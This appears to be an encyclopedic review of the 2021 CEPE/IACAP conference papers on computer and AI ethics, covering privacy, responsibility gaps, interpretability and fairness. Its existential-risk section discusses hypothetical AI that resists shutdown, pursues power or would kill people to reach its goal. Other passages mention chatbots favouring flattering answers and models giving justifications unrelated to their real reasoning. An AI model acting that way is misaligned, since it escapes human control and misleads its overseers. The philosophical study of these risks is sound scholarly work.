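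Capurro looked at Joseph Weizenbaum, an earlier critic of such fixes, after whom INSEIT named the award Capurro received. In 1966 Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a simple program that answered people by rearranging their own words. In its best-known form it imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum was shocked that users confided in it and that his own secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement and depends on human values. For instance, a court could use a program to calculate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, but somebody would still have to choose whether that number should affect the sentence.

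In *Joseph Weizenbaum*, Capurro (2021) called Weizenbaum a *parrhesiastes*, the ancient Greek word for someone who speaks a truth that may put the speaker in danger. Capurro took the idea from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, along with the question of how such a speaker can know that the belief is true. Courage does not prove that a speaker is right, but Capurro thought that Weizenbaum had been right and used his work to criticise present-day talk of "higher intelligences", which he compared to a form of religious belief. FIfF (2022), a German association of computer professionals, republished the text of the lecture in its magazine as part of a feature on Weizenbaum's centenary.

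Weizenbaum's main argument has aged well because it does not depend on computers being incapable of a task. Even if a program could do a judge's work, people would still have to decide whether it should. His claim that values cannot come from computers is more open to dispute, since language models now produce many moral judgements. He could have replied that the values in those judgements come from the people who wrote the training data and trained the model.

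### Taylor, Nissenbaum and Véliz on rules for data

Taylor (2021) wrote in *Responsibility and Reality in Computing Sciences* that the people who write the rules for computing, including lawyers, philosophers, business leaders and researchers, mean different things by words such as "fairness", "responsibility" and "trust". Taylor argued that these differences can lead to useful discussion but can also delay action. Companies then carry on as before, and the result is "governance-by-default". For example, a bank and a civil rights group might both want a fair lending program. If the bank wants the program to predict repayment equally well for every group, and the civil rights group wants equal approval rates, they may agree on a guideline without agreeing on any actual program.

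In their keynotes, Nissenbaum and Véliz defended privacy on different grounds. Nissenbaum (2021), in *Contextual Integrity*, defined privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, meaning a flow that respects the social norms of the setting. A patient expects a doctor to pass a diagnosis to a specialist, but passing the same diagnosis to the patient's employer would break the norms of medicine.

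Nissenbaum contrasted this theory, contextual integrity, with three common ideas: that privacy is control over information about oneself, that protecting it means stopping information from flowing, and that only "sensitive" kinds of information, such as health data, need protection. In her theory, every kind of data is subject to some rule. A patient who clicks "I agree" on a long form has exercised a kind of control, but the diagnosis may still go somewhere it should not. She held that privacy protects social life as well as individuals. Medicine, for instance, works badly if patients are afraid to tell their doctors the truth.

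One difficulty is that norms can be unjust, or may not exist yet for a new technology. When the first chatbots came out, nobody had settled expectations about what their makers may do with users' confessions. Nissenbaum's emphasis on social life offers a partial answer, because people can ask whether a flow of information helps or harms the activity it belongs to. They may still disagree about what that activity is for.

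Véliz (2021) made a more direct political demand in *Why We Should End the Data Economy*. She argued that privacy is a form of power, and that citizens who lose it become weaker relative to companies and governments, which damages democracy. She called privacy the "blindfold of justice" because institutions that know less about people are more likely to treat them impartially. She also thought that large collections of personal data endanger national security, since hostile governments can steal them. In an essay with the same title, she gave everyday examples of unequal treatment, such as personal data affecting the price someone pays or how long they wait on hold for customer service.

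She concluded that nobody should buy or sell personal data. An article in Agenda Pública sets out further measures, including a ban on personalised advertising, a legal duty for data holders to act in people's interests, and a rule that companies may collect data only from people who have opted in.

These extra measures matter because a ban on trade would leave much unequal treatment in place. A shop that tracks its own customers, for example, can charge them different prices without buying any data. Véliz would also ban sales of data that Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity could allow because they fit the norms of their setting. A firm rule is easier to enforce, but Nissenbaum's theory better explains why some free transfers are also wrong, such as a doctor giving patient records to an employer.

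### Relations since 2021

The two societies have met separately since Hamburg. IACAP returned to its yearly conferences, in Santa Clara, Prague and Eugene, Oregon. In July 2025 it met at the University of Twente jointly with AISB, the largest AI society in the United Kingdom, with which it had also held a congress in 2012. IACAP met on its own at the University of Kansas in July 2026. INSEIT held its CEPE conferences in 2023, hosted by the Illinois Institute of Technology, and in 2025, in Rome.

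Both societies' conferences now feature AI prominently, though with different emphases. INSEIT's *Call for Submissions CEPE 2025 Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the Rome theme as "Artificial Intelligence: Normative Implications and Philosophical Challenges". For Kansas, IACAP (2025) included the ethics of AI among sixteen regular tracks and added special tracks on the automation of science, on what people can know through machine learning, and on how philosophers should use language models in their own work.

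Some people remain active in both communities. Philip Brey chaired the Turin conference for CEPE, won the Weizenbaum Award in 2022, and later gave AISB's keynote at the joint conference in Twente. Powers chairs IACAP's awards committee. INSEIT's winter 2026 newsletter, announced by Bottis (2026), includes an interview with Judith Simon as a member of the society.

IACAP's list of conferences, which runs to 2026, includes no joint meeting with INSEIT after Hamburg. The University of Turku names a research team at the Ionian University as INSEIT's collaborator for CEPE 2027 in Finland and does not mention IACAP. Scheduling is not a major obstacle, since IACAP meets every year and could join CEPE whenever it takes place.

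## What did the papers at CEPE/IACAP 2021 say about AI?

Of the 87 individual papers in CEPE/IACAP's *Conference Program* (2021), 59, or about two thirds, have titles that name AI, machine learning, algorithms, robots, autonomous systems, artificial agents or a particular kind of AI. In Turin, where AI was not the theme, 14 of 79 did. Another eight titles from 2021 are borderline, such as those on "moral machines" and "synthetic minds".

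Most of the papers dealt with AI that people were already using or expected to use soon. Two sessions were on privacy, two were on medicine, and others were on discrimination, regulation, responsibility, warfare and the morality of machines. One title mentions existential risk, and another mentions AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want.

The abstracts in CEPE/IACAP's *Report of Contributions* (2021) show what people submitted, which may differ from what they said at the conference. Some sessions included sharply opposed views. In the session on warfare, Jovana Davidovic proposed a ban on weapons whose actions nobody can explain, even if those weapons are good at avoiding civilian casualties. Hunter Cantrell argued that if autonomous weapons became better than soldiers at sparing civilians, civilians would have a right to demand that armies use them. The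 two would disagree about a very accurate weapon whose actions nobody could explain.

In another session, Michael Danner and colleagues presented a neural network that predicts how attractive people will find a face. They reported a correlation of 0.96, where 1 would be perfect, and proposed a way to remove bias. Severin Engelmann and Jens Grossklags, also in that session, criticised programs that infer personality from photographs. Such programs learn from labels that people supply, so they depend on the judgements they are meant to improve on. This objection seems to apply to the attractiveness network too.

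### Does the case for existential risk use "intelligence" in two senses?

Vincent Müller of Eindhoven University of Technology spoke about the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, published the full version that month. They give the argument two premises:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
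- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, the broad ability that humans have, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end.

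A chess program has the second kind of intelligence and deals only with the board. To become dangerous, it would have to look further and realise, for example, that it cannot win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon argue that a machine capable of this should also be able to ask whether winning matters so much. They find it arbitrary to suppose that a superintelligent Go program could work out that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning, but not that some things are more important than Go.

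They consider two repairs. One is to say that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to work out. They reply that people who warn of existential risk have not openly defended this view. The other is to say that a machine might know what is right and not care, but then the argument no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. They end cautiously, accepting that they may be wrong and that badly designed instrumental AI could still do enormous damage. Cannon also asked readers of the forum LessWrong for objections, in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*

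The best reply came within three months from Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) argued that skill at reaching goals is enough for both premises. A superintelligent machine could think about ethics, but it would need a standard to decide whether to change its goal, and its only standard is the goal itself. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would judge a new goal by whether adopting it would produce more paperclips, which it almost never would.

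There are exceptions. A stronger machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine changed its goal to nature conservation, and offer a huge number of paperclips if it agreed. The first machine would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

Häggström admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal. He also accepts that the reply would fail if moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent being can discover them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold, and points out that a mere chance that they do would reduce the risk without removing it.

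Häggström has the stronger argument. Müller and Cannon show that a superintelligence could reconsider its goals, but the danger remains if it might not reconsider them, or might reconsider and keep them. Some people think hard about their aims and still do terrible things. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accordingly uses a weaker form of the orthogonality thesis, in which great intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

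*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticizes the thesis and calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic. It argues that intelligence evolved to help organisms survive and so always comes with values. That may be true of animals, but developers do not make AI by natural selection, and a machine could have values that are bad for people.

Much of the recent argument is about a different premise, that AI systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, nobody has yet found a satisfactory general proof of this. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concludes that the leading defences are too weak to support the case for existential risk. These objections do not show that any particular system is safe.

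### Which human values should AI learn?

Patrick Butlin of King's College London started from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that AI systems should learn people's values from their behaviour and then act on those values. Butlin set aside the difficulty that people value different things, because even one person's values are complicated. A smoker may reach for a cigarette, enjoy it, and sincerely want to quit. An AI system would draw different conclusions from the smoker's choices and from the wish to quit.

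In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, a closely related paper presented as a poster, Butlin considered going deeper, to the "reward function", a person's innate tendency to treat some things as good or bad, from which they learn to value everything else. Food is a reward from birth, whereas people have to learn to value ice cream or books. The reward function is therefore more basic than a person's other values and depends less on circumstances. A life that scored well on it would include food, little pain and probably friendship. It might also include learning, since some psychologists think people find progress in learning rewarding in itself.

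Butlin himself raised the most serious objection, which is that the body generates its own reward signals, so an AI system might produce a "high-reward" life by stimulating the brain directly, much like Nozick's experience machine. People may also have several learning systems with different reward functions, or none that fits the theory. These objections seem decisive against using the reward function alone, but using choices alone is no better, as the smoker shows. Any workable target would have to combine several kinds of value, and somebody would have to decide how much each one counts, because observing people's behaviour can't settle that.

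*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the preference-based approach as still dominant in both theory and practice. It lists combining many people's preferences, the problem Butlin set aside, among the unsolved difficulties. Butlin's question now matters in practice, because developers commonly train chatbots on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and a user may prefer the more flattering answer but, on reflection, wish for the more honest one.

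### Can somebody volunteer to be responsible?

Suppose a surgical robot paralyses a patient, even though the surgeon supervised it properly and its developers could not have foreseen the error. Some philosophers think nobody is then morally responsible, and call this a "responsibility gap". Maximilian Kiener of the University of Oxford asked whether a person could close the gap simply by taking responsibility, much as a patient can make an operation permissible by consenting to it.

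In the published version of *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, Kiener (2022) first rejected an earlier proposal by Champagne and Tonkens that military commanders accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever their autonomous weapons did. Kiener objected that blame requires fault, so an agreement cannot make a faultless commander deserve blame, and a commander who is at fault deserves it anyway. The law does sometimes punish people who are not at fault, but mostly for minor offences that carry little stigma, whereas Champagne and Tonkens were thinking of robots that shoot people who are trying to surrender.

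Kiener proposed that people instead take on answerability, an obligation to explain and justify what was done. They can do this before or after the harm, even if they are not to blame for it. The injured patient would then have someone who owed them an explanation.

One objection is that this leaves the more troubling gap open. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* notes that other philosophers in the debate are asking who deserves punishment, and Kiener accepts that his proposal does not address this. Another problem is that nobody may volunteer, or a hospital may put forward a junior doctor who had no say in buying the robot. According to *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, Lang and colleagues have suggested that the main parties in healthcare should share answerability. This would protect the junior doctor, but each party might then refer the patient to another.

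An answerable person must also be able to explain what happened. Carlos Zednik and Christoph Sebastian Widdau argued in Hamburg that tools for explaining AI can help developers predict and justify what their software does, but do not yet give them enough control over it. Those tools may still suffice for Kiener's purposes, since answerability does not require control.

In 2022 Kiener assumed, only for the sake of argument, that responsibility gaps exist. Kiener (2025) rejects the notion of a gap and argues that AI instead creates an abundance of responsibility. He keeps the idea of taking responsibility, which also appears in a book from the same year that defends a strict form of moral answerability (Kiener 2025). Philosophers still disagree about whether responsibility gaps exist, and *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* lists several who deny that they do.

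### How far must people understand a model?

Paul de Laat, who had already favoured understandable models in Turin, replied in Hamburg to the philosopher Scott Robbins. Robbins thinks that machine learning should never produce the rules for ethical, aesthetic or emotional decisions, because only human reasoning can do that. In his abstract, de Laat distinguishes four positions on high-stakes decisions.

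| Position | What developers may use |
|---|---|
| Accuracy is enough | Any model that performs well |
| Explainable models | Any model whose workings a second model can explain afterwards |
| Interpretable models | Only models that people can understand as they stand, such as score cards |
| No machine learning | Rules that people have reasoned out themselves |

De Laat favored interpretable models. He thought the European Union was wrong to settle for explainable ones, because explanations produced afterwards often don't address what the people affected want to know. He also thought Robbins went too far, because an interpretable model lets people see its assumptions and dispute them.

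Robbins could answer that a readable rule may still be a bad one. Suppose a parole score card deducts points for every change of address, because prisoners who had moved often were more likely to reoffend. The rule is easy to read, but nobody has given a reason to keep such people in prison longer. De Laat could reply that a lawyer can at least challenge a visible rule. This is a good answer if somebody has the power to remove the rule. But it would not solve a problem Catherine Greene raised at the same conference, which is that the data behind such predictions often lump together very different cases. The results are then unreliable however simple the model is.

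Hajo Greif argued that a model can be "transparent enough" for its purpose even when nobody can trace every step. The argument is more convincing for a weather forecast than for a prison sentence, because a prisoner is entitled to reasons for the sentence.

The European Union has since kept to the position de Laat criticised. Its AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output. Language models make his worry more serious, because they can write a fluent justification for any decision, and the justification may have little to do with how they reached the decision.

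### Do people take advantage of cooperative machines?

Jurgis Karpus and four colleagues at LMU Munich asked how fairly people treat AI. They ran nine experiments in which people played economic games, either with another person or with an AI agent that imitated typical human behaviour. In these games, both players do well if they cooperate, but a player can often do better by taking advantage of a cooperative partner. People played each game only once, so they didn't have to worry about revenge or reputation.

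Participants cooperated less with the AI agents than with people, even though they expected both to be equally cooperative. The difference came from a greater willingness to exploit cooperation from a machine, rather than from distrust.

The result matters for machines that act among people, even if the participants did nothing wrong. A program has no use for money, so arguably nobody loses when a player cheats it. But if drivers know that a self-driving car will always give way, they may cut in front of it when they would have let a human driver go, and its passengers will arrive late. AI agents now book, buy and write messages for their users, so someone who exploits an agent may be taking something from a person. To find out whether people would hold back in such cases, researchers would need to tell the players who stands to lose.

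### Should strict rules govern moral machines?

Several papers were about machines that make moral decisions. Ava Thomas Wright of California Polytechnic State University argued that explicit rules can and must govern such machines. Wright took the most important rules from Immanuel Kant's "duties of right", which others may rightfully enforce and to which everyone can consent. People can't all consent to a vague rule, so these duties have to be precise. Wright concluded that machine learning alone will never produce a moral machine, because nobody can formally prove that a machine made that way will obey the law.

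Selmer Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar G. and Michael Giancola of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute also relied on logic, but asked how to build a robot that would be ethical by Confucian standards. The psychologist Richard Nisbett and his colleagues have claimed that East Asian reasoning is "dialectical" and more tolerant of contradictions than Western reasoning. The Rensselaer group proposed a logic for weighing conflicting arguments over time, which they thought could capture both styles of reasoning, and supported it with computer simulations.

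Christian Herzog of the University of Lübeck thought that turning ethics into formal rules was risky in itself. Moral problems are often badly defined, and a formal version has to simplify them. Above all, people who can't read the formalism are at a disadvantage in any argument about it. His ideal, taken from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is a moral discussion in which everyone can take part.

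Wright and Herzog draw opposite conclusions from a shared concern for consent. Wright argues that people cannot agree to a rule until they know exactly what it says, while Herzog argues that many people will not know what a rule says if it is written in logic. Societies deal with the same difficulty in ordinary law through lawyers, courts and elected legislators. Wright's approach would need something similar, and it best suits narrow matters such as traffic rules, where the law is already fairly precise.

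Fei Song and Shing Hay Felix Yeung proposed a compromise in which explicit programming would handle complex moral problems and a network trained on ordinary people's judgements would supply moral sensitivity. Today's chatbots are also something of a mixture, since developers train them on examples and often give them written principles. These principles are in ordinary language, which is easier for the public to read than logic but much harder to verify. Herzog's concern has therefore become less pressing for chatbots, but they still don't meet Wright's demand for proof.

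### Computer ethics and the newer ethics of AI

By 2021 computer scientists had devised many measures of fairness, and companies, governments and professional bodies had published many lists of ethical principles for AI. The papers in Hamburg drew on these measures and principles but also criticized them.

Peter Remmers and Pola Schwöbel argued that anyone who chooses a measure of fairness also chooses a view of justice, usually without admitting it. They wanted developers to state their moral goals first. They also wanted measures that track a decision's effects over time, because a policy such as affirmative action aims to make society fairer later on. Jascha Bareis and Anja Folberth objected more broadly that measures of fairness assess how a program treats individuals and miss the social conditions that made them unequal.

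Philip Brey and Brandt Dainow tried to make principles more useful to developers. They turned six values into 28 requirements, and those into 85 guidelines for the different stages of a design project. Bernd Stahl, who had chaired ETHICOMP's steering committee, and four co-authors looked at what organisations that use AI were already doing. Their study included ten case studies and five scenarios.

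Other speakers doubted that guidelines change anything. In their proposal for a panel on the economics of AI, Anupam Guha and three colleagues noted that companies use biased medical data because it is free and better data is expensive. They also cited research in which telling software engineers to consider ACM's code of ethics, the subject of the closing session in Turin, had no observed effect. Busra Kilic and Erkan Saka interviewed 24 people for a study of AI start-ups in Turkey. Most agreed that privacy, transparency and accountability were essential, but thought they were not a job for technical staff.

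That finding is a problem for any set of guidelines, including Brey and Dainow's, because developers will not follow 85 guidelines if they think ethics is somebody else's work. Computer ethics also has most to offer the newer field here, since the duties of computing professionals have been among its subjects from the beginning. A panel from Tilburg University described one practical approach. Merel Noorman helped to run two experimental clinics where teams working on systems to manage crowds in cities could get help with protecting the public interest in their projects.

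Charlotte Bilsing of the University of Hamburg considered the workers who label data and check results for AI companies through online platforms, often for less than the minimum wage. Sometimes they do work that customers believe a machine is doing. Both the measures and the principles tend to leave these workers out, so a program could pass every test of fairness towards its users and still depend on such low-paid work.
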